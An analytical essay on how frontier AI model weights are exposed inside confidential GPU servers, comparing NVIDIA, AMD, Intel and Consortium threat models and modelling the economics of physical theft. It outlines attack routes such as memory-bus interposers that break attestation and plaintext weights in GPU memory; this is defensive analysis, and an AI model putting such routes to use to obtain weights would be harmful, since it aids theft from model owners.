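# The value of frontier model weights and the cost of physical attacks on confidential GPUs

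## How model weights sit in a confidential GPU

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on it. The computation runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. NVIDIA has offered this feature on its data-centre GPUs since the H100, and an AI company can use it to run a model on somebody else's servers. Makers of such hardware treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, meaning that they do not promise to resist them, usually because such an attack should cost more than it yields. That argument is weaker for the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time), because they may be worth billions of dollars and a thief has to copy them only once.

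The answer depends first on where the weights are while the model runs, and in what form.

### Why the weights have to be readable

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the architecture, which fixes the operations and their order, they make up the model, and anyone who has both can run and alter it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) adds that a competitor with a copy can serve the model at negligible marginal cost.

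Frontier model weights are easy to encrypt on disk, but the GPU needs their actual values to run the model. To produce each piece of an answer, it multiplies the user's input, in the form of lists of numbers, by large matrices of weights. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would in principle remove this need, but the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic judged it too immature for models of this size in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The weights therefore have to exist unencrypted somewhere, and confidential computing tries to confine them to a small area that is hard to reach.

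A model with one trillion weights (also called parameters), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them could hold the weights, with almost no room left for the working data of users' requests. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters at one byte each, and the smallest deployment in vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* guide uses 16 GPUs.

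Its successor Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and came close to the frontier models of the time on the benchmarks in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Moonshot stores most of the weights in four bits each, which reduces the file to 1.56 terabytes. AMD (2026) fits it on eight of its MI355X GPUs, at about 205 gigabytes of weights per GPU, while the recipe in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* guide uses 32 H200s or 16 of the newer GB200s for one copy. Moonshot publishes the weights of both models, and their sizes give a fair idea of the scale of closed models.

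Splitting the model across GPUs makes it harder to steal. In AMD's arrangement, each GPU holds a slice of nearly every large matrix, so one GPU contains roughly an eighth of the model, which cannot run by itself. An attacker who reads GPUs one at a time needs all eight slices, although they could come from different servers if the operator loads every copy the same way. Terabyte files are also harder to move out over a network unnoticed, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. Their size is much less of an obstacle to someone in the building, because a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive.

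### The route through an H100

An H100 comes as a GPU package, a sealed unit that holds the GPU chip and, right beside it, stacks of fast memory known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The package sits in a server with an ordinary processor (CPU), and a standard link, PCIe, joins the two. On the CPU the model owner's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a virtual machine whose memory the processor isolates and encrypts against the host, that is, against the operator's own software on the same server. The weights pass through all of these:

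| Where the weights are | Form | What keeps outsiders away |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Ciphertext | Encryption under the owner's key |
| Confidential virtual machine | Ciphertext in the memory modules, plaintext inside the CPU | Encryption under the CPU's key, plus access control |
| Staging buffer and PCIe link | Ciphertext | Encryption under a session key; the host can read the buffer |
| HBM in the GPU package | Plaintext | Access control and the package itself |

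The owner encrypts the weights before uploading them and stores the key in a key management system, a service that controls who can use it. A thief who copies the encrypted file can't read the weights without the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic still count that as a loss, since the thief can keep the file and decrypt it later if the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

The machine must be verified before the key is released. The host switches the GPU into confidential mode and resets it, and the GPU's firmware wipes the memory and sets up a hardware firewall. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, then opens a session with the GPU, and the two agree on a shared secret from which they derive their encryption keys. The GPU then produces an attestation, a signed report that lets a remote party check what the hardware is and what it is running. Gu, Valdez and colleagues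 (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed this process on an H100 server, largely by intercepting messages between the driver and the GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU at manufacture. The GPU combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a signing key, and the report it signs contains 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings. A verifier checks that the signature chains back to NVIDIA's root certificate and compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

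In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the confidential virtual machine sends the key management system an attestation document containing a temporary public key. If the document passes the check, the system encrypts the data key to that public key, so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the check normally happens once, at start-up. Someone who could forge the document's signature would therefore receive the key to the weights the same way a legitimate customer does, without touching a GPU.

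Once the virtual machine has the key, it decrypts the weights. They are in plaintext inside the CPU, but an engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts everything sent to the memory modules, using a key unique to that virtual machine. The operator's software cannot read this memory through the normal route, and a probe on the wires to the modules would pick up ciphertext.

The GPU cannot read the weights directly, so the driver encrypts them a second time, under the session key, and places them in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which anyone who controls the host can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. In its introduction to confidential computing on the H100, NVIDIA put the transfer speed at roughly 4 gigabytes a second, so filling one GPU takes about 20 seconds.

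The part of NVIDIA's software that moves model weights is closed, so Gu and colleagues could only infer how it protects them, and they mark it as unknown in their table of data paths. On the paths they could inspect, they found exposed metadata, such as the positions of commands in a queue and timing that could indicate the size of a transfer. They report no leak of weights.

NVIDIA openly states that the weights are in plaintext once they are in HBM. They are protected there by access control. The firewall stops the CPU and neighbouring GPUs from reading the protected region, and confidential mode switches off the debugging port and the performance counters. Gu and colleagues tested part of this protection by reading the whole 16-megabyte window of control registers that the GPU exposes to the host. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent of the fields returned zero and only 0.02 per cent returned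 a value. This is good evidence that the host's software can see very little, but it doesn't apply to a probe on the memory's wiring, because the firewall only controls requests that arrive through the normal interfaces and doesn't encrypt the stored bits. Jain and colleagues also describe HBM as unencrypted in both the H100 and the later Blackwell generation.

The weights also stay in the same place in memory while the service runs. The server loads them once, then reads them, unchanged, for every piece of every answer. Common serving software stores them in large continuous blocks in a predictable order. Jain and colleagues argue that a raw copy of the memory is therefore enough to rebuild the model, even without the software's record of where everything is stored. They propose shuffling the layout to raise the attacker's cost, but acknowledge that this does not provide secrecy.

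All this assumes that confidential mode is on. With it off, the PCIe link carries plaintext too. Jain and colleagues write that most inference (the running of a trained model) is done without confidential mode, which they attribute to an added delay of 10 to 20 per cent. NVIDIA more recently measured a throughput loss of 1 to 7.5 per cent on its own Blackwell GPUs, so performance is becoming a weaker reason to leave the mode off.

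### Three places to attack

A person with tools can work on the server's memory modules, on the links between components, or inside the GPU package.

The memory modules are the easiest to reach, since they sit in sockets on the server's main board and can be removed by hand. The attacker puts an interposer, a device that records or alters signals, between a module and its socket. This is a bus attack, and in a confidential virtual machine the data on the bus is encrypted. Even so, KU Leuven reports that its researchers built a memory interposer for less than 50 euros and used it to extract sensitive information from protected servers. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying that it breaks the attestation of AMD's confidential virtual machines on fully patched systems. The key management system relies on attestation, so an attack on a memory module could expose the weights even though they never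 cross that bus unencrypted.

PCIe is the most familiar target among the links. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) note in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that engineers routinely use PCIe analysers to debug new hardware, and Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt neural networks without loss from PCIe traffic alone. To protect against such attacks, NVIDIA encrypts PCIe traffic in confidential mode. NVLink is the faster connection between GPUs. When eight GPUs of the H100's generation (Hopper) work together in NVIDIA's protected mode, the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted; Blackwell encrypts it. While a model is answering, that traffic consists mostly of intermediate results, so a tap there threatens the users' data more than the weights.

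A model that needs 16 H100s has to span two servers, because the protected mode gives at most eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine. The network between the servers needs its own encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of connections between accelerators out of their design.

The GPU package has no internal socket where an attacker could insert an interposer. The attacker has to open the package and reach the wiring or the memory, which makes this an invasive package attack. A successful attack exposes the plaintext, but the GPU has to survive the operation, because HBM loses its contents soon after losing power and the firmware wipes it at every reset. Gu and colleagues list such probing as out of scope and describe it as difficult, with a high chance of destroying the silicon. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, is more pessimistic and argues that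 TEEs were never meant to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing with them internally.

The economic argument is therefore most plausible for the package, provided nobody can get the keys more cheaply at the memory modules.

### Who can stand next to the machine

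Confidential computing assumes that an attacker, possibly the hardware's owner, may control everything outside the TEE. In practice, people differ a good deal in how close they can get to the hardware and for how long.

An outside intruder is the least likely to succeed. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* concedes that no random attacker can walk into a Google data centre and start fitting interposers, but the guarantee then depends entirely on the building keeping people out, including insiders. Technicians are already inside and open servers as part of their job. The KU Leuven attack needs only a short time at the machine, and the researchers named rogue cloud employees and data-centre technicians as realistic attackers, along with law enforcement and anyone who handles memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

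A GPU loses the model weights when it loses power, so a repair contractor has no weights to steal from a GPU on a workbench. However, the contractor could add something to a board or memory module that then goes into a working server.

The cloud operator has the most freedom because it owns the servers, chooses where each job runs and can keep a machine powered and undisturbed for months. Sometimes the customer has the same freedom. In April 2026, NVIDIA's Ian Buck announced in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that Google's Gemini models were available in preview on Blackwell GPUs through Google Distributed Cloud, so that customers could use them wherever their most sensitive data resides. That can be the customer's own data centre, where the customer's staff, not Google's, have access to the machine room.

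## What the industry says about physical attacks

Companies that build confidential computing products publish threat models, which list the attacks a product should withstand and those it need not. These threat models conflict on physical attacks, most sharply over the server's memory modules. The companies also have different reasons for excluding physical attacks, and only some concern the cost of an attack.

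### The Consortium's goal

The usual reference is the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). The Consortium is a Linux Foundation project in which hardware and software vendors agree on definitions and standards. Its goal is to make the data inside a TEE so hard to reach for a machine's owner or operator that trying is no longer an "economically or logically viable" attack. (It also mentions the machine's "pwner", hacker slang for somebody who has taken it over.)

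The Consortium qualifies this by saying that viability depends on the attacker, and that nation states and some academic institutions may judge it differently. Academics presumably do so because they attack systems in order to publish the results. The Consortium adds that no security is absolute, although TEEs can make attacks significantly harder.

This is the closest the industry comes to an official economic argument, but it is a goal, offered without evidence that any product has met it. The Consortium does not estimate the cost of an attack or account for the value of the data. A bus attack could be worth its cost if it obtained the weights of a frontier model, even if it would not be for a list of customer addresses.

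The Consortium sorts physical attacks into basic ones, which confidential computing should resist, and sophisticated ones, which are out of scope. Basic attacks include chilling memory chips and reading what remains in them (a cold boot attack), monitoring buses and caches, and plugging an attack device into an existing port such as PCIe. Sophisticated attacks, such as chip scraping and probing with an electron microscope, typically need long-term or invasive access to the hardware. Tampering with a CPU at the factory is also out of scope. Attacks that alter data or replay old data fall into a grey area where vendors differ.

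An attack counts as sophisticated if it needs a long time or has to break into the hardware, regardless of cost. An interposer under a memory module counts as basic, since it sits in an ordinary socket and monitors a bus. An operator might leave one in place for months, but the attack doesn't require it. Opening a GPU package is clearly sophisticated.

### NVIDIA's promise about interposers

NVIDIA adopted the Consortium's scheme. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) gives three goals for the H100. One is that interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory (the standard server memory modules) cannot leak data or code. The paper lists basic physical attacks as in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Nertney and Mandakolathur kept both the goal and the lists when they extended the paper to Blackwell in August 2025. Neither version defines "sophisticated".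 The Consortium's examples are the obvious guide, since NVIDIA describes its goals as aligned with the Consortium's charter, but customers can't hold NVIDIA to those examples because it hasn't defined the boundary itself.

NVIDIA can keep the PCIe half of this promise by itself, using the GPU's own encryption. This encryption mixes a changing value into each message, so the same data sent twice produces different ciphertext. For the DDR half, NVIDIA relies on the CPU vendors, AMD or Intel in its current products.

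NVIDIA's engineers consider the HBM inside the GPU package secure against common tools for physical attack, such as interposers. They leave it unencrypted, so the GPU can use its memory at full speed. This reasoning is sensible for common tools, but it leaves out what an uncommon tool would cost and who could afford it.

NVIDIA's 2026 guidance on deploying proprietary models covers model owners whose weights run on someone else's machines. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform operator has to keep the service available and launch it correctly, but must not get unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. NVIDIA lists physical attack among the things this arrangement does not protect against, without distinguishing basic attacks from sophisticated ones. Read literally, this withdraws the promise about interposers. The wording may only be shorthand, but the readers of this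 guidance are the people whose weights are at risk. NVIDIA's own summary of the protection is more careful. It says that people with privileged access, including data-centre staff, should not be able to see the weights "through normal platform control", which would not include using an interposer.

### Where AMD and Intel stop

AMD (2020) introduced SEV-SNP, the version of its confidential virtual machines that NVIDIA recommends, and wrote that it can block cold boot attacks. AMD excluded attacks on the integrity of memory in a running machine, such as manipulating the memory bus, on the grounds that they are "very complex" and need significant local access and resources. Of all the exclusions, this one is most clearly based on the difficulty and expense of the attack, and KU Leuven's cheap interposer undermined that reasoning five years later.

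In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer to extract secrets from servers with DDR5 memory, the generation used in the latest machines. In a reply of a few lines, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, and cited the threat table in the 2020 paper.

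The table doesn't quite support that. Under physical attacks, it has one entry for analysing memory offline and one for corrupting the memory of a running machine, but none for silently recording the bus. AMD itself describes the new attack as a breach of confidentiality. Either AMD widened the exclusion in 2025 or it had always intended the exclusion to cover more than the table lists. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to researchers at KU Leuven and other universities, contains the same refusal with better justification, since that attack actively interferes with how addresses map to memory.

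Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research does not change its earlier statement that such interposer attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) gave more detail in a technical paper the next month. Intel's processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and under a given key the same block at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who keeps watching the bus can therefore build a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext, at least where the data takes few different values. The changing value in NVIDIA's PCIe encryption prevents this. Intel rates its protection of secrecy against physical attacks as "partial", meaning that it works against an attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, as in a cold boot attack. It says it offers no protection against physical replay.

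Intel once promised stronger protection against physical attacks with SGX, its older TEE, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The original version protected memory against attackers who tried to read, alter or replay its contents. To check a memory access, the processor fetched several levels of a tree of counters kept in memory. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) explain in *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that Intel gave up the tree on servers because of the memory and bandwidth it used. This overhead mattered little when programs protected small amounts of data, but it became a heavy burden once customers wanted to put whole applications inside SGX.

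Intel's engineers removed the tree, which had protected against physical tampering and replay. They treated the choice as a trade-off between performance and security, and noted that the remaining encryption could only stop a physical attacker who sees the ciphertext once. Intel had therefore published the weakness four years before the DDR5 attack exploited it, and had accepted it to avoid the performance loss from the defence. The engineers' explanation does not mention how much an attacker would have to spend.

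SecurityWeek reports that after an earlier interposer attack in 2025, Intel urged customers to guard their machines physically and pointed them to TME-MK, a form of memory encryption with several keys, as additional protection. Intel's November paper rates TME-MK as "partial" for secrecy and as no defence against physical replay, so customers who follow this advice still depend mostly on physical security.

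The positions compare as follows:

| Physical attack | Consortium | NVIDIA's white papers | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold boot | In scope | In scope as a basic attack | In scope | In scope |
| Recording a live memory bus | In scope | In scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Altering data on a live memory bus | Varies by vendor | In scope if it leaks data | Out of scope | Out of scope |
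| Opening the chip package | Out of scope | Apparently out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The conflict over recording the bus matters most for model weights. NVIDIA promises that interposers on DDR memory will not leak data, but it relies on AMD and Intel to prevent such leaks, and both companies decline to do so. The researchers behind the DDR5 attack told SecurityWeek that, as well as exposing the CPU's memory, it breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because trust in the GPU depends on the CPU's confidential virtual machine. A model owner who read only the white paper would reasonably think that NVIDIA protected against this.

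Such misunderstandings seem to be common. According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), none of the three chipmakers states its exclusions prominently, and many users of the technology make wrong or misleading public claims about its protections.

### The economic argument in four premises

None of these documents contains the claim that a physical attack costs more than the data it exposes is worth. AMD discussed the attacker's costs but not the potential gain. The Consortium implicitly compares the two when it uses the word "viable", but only in describing a goal. NVIDIA's white paper reprints an IBM chart on the cost of data breaches, which provides a figure for what is at stake, but none of the documents gives a figure for the cost of an attack.

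Anyone who wants to defend the exclusions on economic grounds has to assemble the argument from these weaker claims. It needs four premises:

1. A physical attack on a TEE is costly in equipment, skill and time at the machine.
2. The yield per machine is small, because a machine holds only the data of the customers who are using it.
3. Attackers respond to cost, and leave an attack alone if it costs more than it yields or if there is an easier way in.
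4. Guarded sites cover the rest, including attackers who don't care about the cost.

If all of them hold, a chipmaker can exclude physical attacks without exposing its customers to much risk.

AMD's 2020 paper supports the premise about cost, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's goal assumes that most attackers respond to cost. The clearest statement about guarded sites is in the Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), whose lead editor works at NVIDIA. It concedes that confidential computing does not protect against all physical attacks and that protection also depends on the data centre's physical security.

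Vendors' designs reflect the premise about yield, though no vendor states it. AMD gives each virtual machine its own memory key. NVIDIA's session keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. A thief who breaks one machine's memory encryption therefore has to start again on the next.

Attestation keys are an exception, because an attacker with a key from one genuine processor can obtain secrets from owners who never used that machine. Model weights are another, since a thief needs only one copy. Because an attacker can gain so much, the argument has to depend on the cost of the attack and on the guards.

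### Where the argument works

This is a good argument for most customers. Without confidential computing, someone who takes over a cloud company's host software can remotely read the memory of every virtual machine on every server they control. Confidential computing makes this much harder, and a physical attacker has to work on one machine at a time.

To steal a hospital's patient records through a physical attack, a thief would have to find out which of many thousands of servers is running the hospital's virtual machine, get someone with an interposer into that room, and hope that the operator doesn't move the job in the meantime. Tricking a hospital employee out of a password is much cheaper. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* raises concerns about insiders but still calls relying on data-centre security reasonable for most threat models.

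Large cloud companies also have reasons not to attack their customers' workloads. Johnson and colleagues say these companies want to host other people's work without having access to it, and they list the provider's reputation among the things a TEE protects. Such a company would gain little from stealing one customer's database and could lose a large part of its business if anyone found interposers in its servers.

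Intel's original SGX showed that hardware can resist attacks on the memory bus, but this protection slows every server and takes up some of its memory, even though the great majority will never be physically attacked. A chipmaker that sells one product to hospitals, banks and AI companies will tend to design for the typical customer.

The industry recommends confidential computing even for frontier model weights, which are far from typical. In the 2026 paper where it concedes that confidential computing depends on physical security, the Confidential Computing Consortium suggests the most demanding level of the technology for a customer's most critical assets, and gives proprietary AI models as an example of what it can keep confidential.

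### When the operator is the attacker

The most serious objection is that the guards work for the operator. In its 2022 definition of a TEE, the Confidential Computing Consortium counts the infrastructure's owner among the possible unauthorised parties, along with "anyone else with physical access to the hardware". After the DDR5 attack, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* contains the same complaint, that cloud providers have physical access to every server they operate, which is the threat confidential computing claims to address.

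One of Schneier's readers, Rob Stubbs, replied that a CPU can hardly protect a whole system against every physical threat. That would take the anti-tamper mechanisms of a hardware security module, a hardened device for storing keys. He sees the main benefits of a TEE as shielding data from malicious code on the same machine and letting customers verify what is running.

Schneier's sentence is wrong about what AMD promised, since AMD had excluded at least some live attacks on memory since 2020. But it is right about the Consortium's definition, and about what a customer would gather from the usual sales pitch, which is that the operator no longer needs to be trustworthy. The vendors promise protection against what an operator can do through software, but much weaker protection against what its staff can do with physical access. A company that doesn't trust its operator has little reason to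 trust the operator's staff with that access.

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, reached a similar view four weeks before the DDR5 attack became public. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of attacker: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access (such as a malicious cloud provider), and the manufacturer or its suppliers. ANSSI observes that commercial providers often present confidential computing as equal to running the work on one's own premises, and therefore as resistant to physical attack, even though the hardware vendors explicitly exclude such attacks.

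ANSSI considers confidential computing too weak to stop a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, even if those attacks use only software. Researchers have regularly bypassed its protections over the past ten years, and cloud providers often add their own code to a customer's confidential virtual machine without letting the customer inspect that code. No TEE of this kind has passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products.

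The agency still recommends turning on confidential virtual machines wherever they are available, as an additional layer of protection. But it says customers who fear targeted attacks by their provider should move to one they trust, or buy and guard their own hardware. This is sensible advice for a model owner, though it gives up most of what made confidential computing attractive, which was the chance to run weights safely on machines owned by people they don't trust.

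A remote customer also has no good way to check that a site is guarded. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), an attestation report identifies the hardware and software but not who operates the machine. A genuine processor can produce a valid report in a guarded data center or in somebody's garage, so the customer has to take the location on trust or find other evidence for it.

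## When a physical attack pays for itself

The industry's argument compares the cost of an attack with its yield. The comparison gives very different results for ordinary customer data and for model weights.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a thief is considering an attempt on one server. On average, the attempt pays if

p × G > c + F/k + q × D

On the left, p is the chance of success and G is what a success is worth to the thief. On the right, c is the marginal cost of each attempt, such as a bribe, an interposer or some hours of analysis. F is the fixed cost of developing the attack, and k is the number of attempts it is spread over. The last term is the expected penalty, the chance q of getting caught multiplied by the damage D this would do to the thief.

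In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014) uses a simpler version, in which the expected gain has to exceed the cost. Herley averages the gain over all attempts, including failures, and includes in the cost the expense of finding a victim and turning access into money.

The European Union's guidance for certifying smartcards also separates fixed from marginal cost. Under ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), evaluators rate every attack in two phases. "Identification" covers inventing and demonstrating the attack, and ends with a script. "Exploitation" covers repeating the attack on another card. Evaluators assume that a different attacker does this using the script, often needing less time and skill. If the original attacker has extracted a master key common to all the cards, the attack doesn't need to be repeated, so exploitation adds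 no points to the rating.

Model weights resemble such a master key, because every copy of a deployed model contains the same ones.

### One attack on two targets

The figures in this example are invented. An attack on a server's memory costs $200,000 to develop and $5,000 per attempt, and it works half the time. The thief has a 2 per cent chance of being caught on each attempt. Being caught would cost the thief the equivalent of $500,000, so the expected penalty is $10,000 per attempt.

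Suppose one thief uses the attack on servers that each hold a different company's customer records, worth $2,000 per server, and plans 100 attempts. Another uses it on servers that all hold the same model weights, worth $100 million to whoever copies them.

| Per attempt | Customer records | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $1,000 | $50,000,000 |
| Marginal cost | $5,000 | $5,000 |
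| Share of fixed cost | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected penalty | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Average result | Loss of $16,000 | Profit of $49,785,000 |

The records thief can't make the attack profitable by targeting more servers. Even if the fixed cost per attempt fell to zero, the thief would still lose $14,000 on each one. Over 100 attempts, the chance of getting caught at least once is 87 per cent. The attack would pay only if the records on each server were worth more than $34,000.

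A thief who wants the weights needs only one success, so that one theft has to cover the whole fixed cost. But the attempt still breaks even at a success rate of about 0.2 per cent. If development cost $20 million instead, a 20 per cent chance would be enough. A failed attempt changes little, because the thief has already paid for the development and can buy another chance at $100 million for another $15,000.

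Splitting the model across GPUs makes theft only slightly less profitable. If the thief had to read each of eight slices successfully, that would take 16 attempts on average. The expected cost would rise from $215,000 to $440,000, still less than half a per cent of the weights' value.

### Who gets singled out

Herley asked why most internet users escape harm although they ignore most security advice. Even if there were two million cybercriminals, two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most people never meet a determined attacker. Criminals who want to make a living from so many people need scalable attacks, whose cost grows much more slowly than the number of victims. Spam is scalable, but attacks that require physical proximity aren't, because getting close to a million people costs far more than getting close to one. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks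 Go?* (2011) makes the same point about guessing passwords. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the information is worth.

An attacker who works on victims one at a time has to choose them well. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800 with an attacker who spends an hour at the minimum wage on each victim. For $2,800, that attacker can approach 386 people, so must earn roughly 900,000 times as much per person to match the spammer's return. This is feasible only if a few targets hold most of the value and the attacker can tell which ones they are.

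Targets worth attacking are hard to find when they are rare. Herley guesses that perhaps one screen, printer or keyboard in 100,000 would repay a physical snooping attack. An attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts would have to find a visible trait that is 5,000 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among the rest.

This is a strong argument for leaving physical attacks out of scope for ordinary cloud customers, but for including them when the target is frontier weights. Few targets concentrate so much value. AI companies advertise their models and often announce which cloud runs them. A technician still has to learn which racks serve the model, but after that every server in those racks is worth attacking.

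Another of Herley's obstacles for a thief who wants cash is that access is hard to turn into money. Stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the balances of the accounts they open, partly because banks reverse fraudulent transfers. Weights have few potential buyers, and a buyer who offered the model publicly might reveal that it had stolen weights. The weights can therefore be worth little to a technician acting alone but a great deal to a company or government that wants to run the model itself and might hire the technician.

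### Many copies of one secret

A popular AI service runs many copies of its model, which gives thieves many places to try. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If N servers each face one independent attempt, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 per cent, the total risk is 10 per cent for ten servers, 63 per cent for 100 and over 99 per cent for 500. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent across 1,000 servers, an owner would need to reduce p to about one in 100,000.

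An attacker is unlikely to fit interposers to 500 servers in one building unnoticed. The number of attempts actually made is what matters, but these can come from different attackers, at different sites, over several years. RAND similarly cautions that its feasibility scores rate a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success is higher if many operations are likely.

Extra layers of defence can offset large numbers of attempts. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers an attacker who has to defeat several independent defences in the same attempt, so their failure rates multiply. Two defences that each fail one time in ten give a p of 1 per cent. A third lowers it to 0.1 per cent, which is enough to offset a tenfold increase in attempts. Across 100 servers, the third defence cuts the risk of at least one success from 63 per cent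 to just under 10 per cent.

This is encouraging for networks with many separate defences, but guards, memory encryption and attestation don't give a confidential GPU server three separate layers. A technician is already past the guards, and the DDR5 interposer defeated memory encryption and attestation together.

Attempts can also depend on one another. Lohn points out that worms and botnets repeat the same attack, so their attempts typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. If a thief's interposer doesn't work with a certain memory system, it will fail on every one of 500 identical servers, and the formula will overstate the danger.

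An alarm matters even more. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of alerting the operator, who then searches every server and ends the campaign. The thief's total chance of success can't exceed one in six, however many servers there are.

Attackers also benefit from learning. In Lohn's model of this, an attacker who has beaten a defence once can beat it every time, so the number of attempts needed grows only in proportion to the number of defences. Detection is then essential. If there are fifteen defences, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and every attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through is less than 5 per cent.

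That result doesn't apply well to hardware. Lohn assumes that the defender repairs everything after discovering an attack, for example by resetting passwords and patching software. An operator can remove an interposer, but can't patch an encryption scheme built into the processor. The attacker can also buy the same model of server and practise on it without failed attempts alerting the operator.

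### Why the owner cannot cancel stolen weights

Stolen weights run on the thief's own computers without contacting the owner, so the owner can't disable them. Training a new model gives the owner something better to sell, but the thief can still use the old one. A stolen password or attestation key, by contrast, is useful only while someone else's system accepts it, so a company can change the password and a chipmaker can revoke the key of a compromised processor.

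ENISA's guidance compares two smartcards to show how much revocation matters. One holds only its own key, which the operator deactivates within days of learning that the card is missing, so an attack that takes a week isn't practical. The other holds a key shared by the whole system, and an attack on it may succeed even if it takes a year. The guidance suggests a general limit of three to five years for the length of an attack, roughly the time it takes for new cards and keys to replace the old ones.

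How long a thief can spend extracting model weights and still profit depends on how quickly the model becomes outdated. The weights lose commercial value as better models appear, so a thief who needs two years may end up with a model no better than those available for free. The model's capabilities stay the same, however, including any that made it dangerous.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It also notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. An alarm at the data centre is therefore useful only if it goes off before the weights leave. By contrast, a company that discovers the theft of a password database a week later can still prevent much of the damage.

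### Gain, loss and harm

People who say that an attack should cost more than it yields usually mean what it yields to the attacker. The owner's loss and the harm to third parties can be much larger or smaller than that gain. A rival state that quietly studies a stolen model may gain a lot while the owner loses hardly any customers. A saboteur who publishes the weights earns nothing, but may destroy most of the model's commercial value and make it available to anyone who wants to misuse it.

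*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separates what criminals earn from what their crimes cost everyone else. It compares cybercrime to stealing copper wire from a railway signalling system. The thief makes a little cash, but the damage costs tens of thousands to repair and disrupts thousands of people's lives. The botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of all spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over a billion dollars on spam prevention.

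The attacker's gain helps predict whether an attack will happen. Spending on prevention should depend on the chance of a theft multiplied by the sum of the owner's loss and the harm to everyone else.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the thief $20 million and bring in $10 million, while the owner would lose $200 million and third parties would suffer $2 billion in harm. By the industry's argument, the weights are safe because the thief would lose money. But if there is even a 1 per cent chance that somebody steals them anyway, perhaps because they misjudge the costs or have motives other than money, the expected loss is $2 million for the owner and $22 million for the owner and third parties together. An owner who counted only its own losses would therefore not buy most of the protection that is worthwhile overall.

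*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the standard model of how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. The firm starts with an expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that someone attacks and the chance that the attack succeeds. Spending reduces the chance of success, but each additional dollar achieves less than the one before, so the firm should stop when the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the original expected loss. In one of their examples, a firm that expects to lose $400,000 should spend $100,000.

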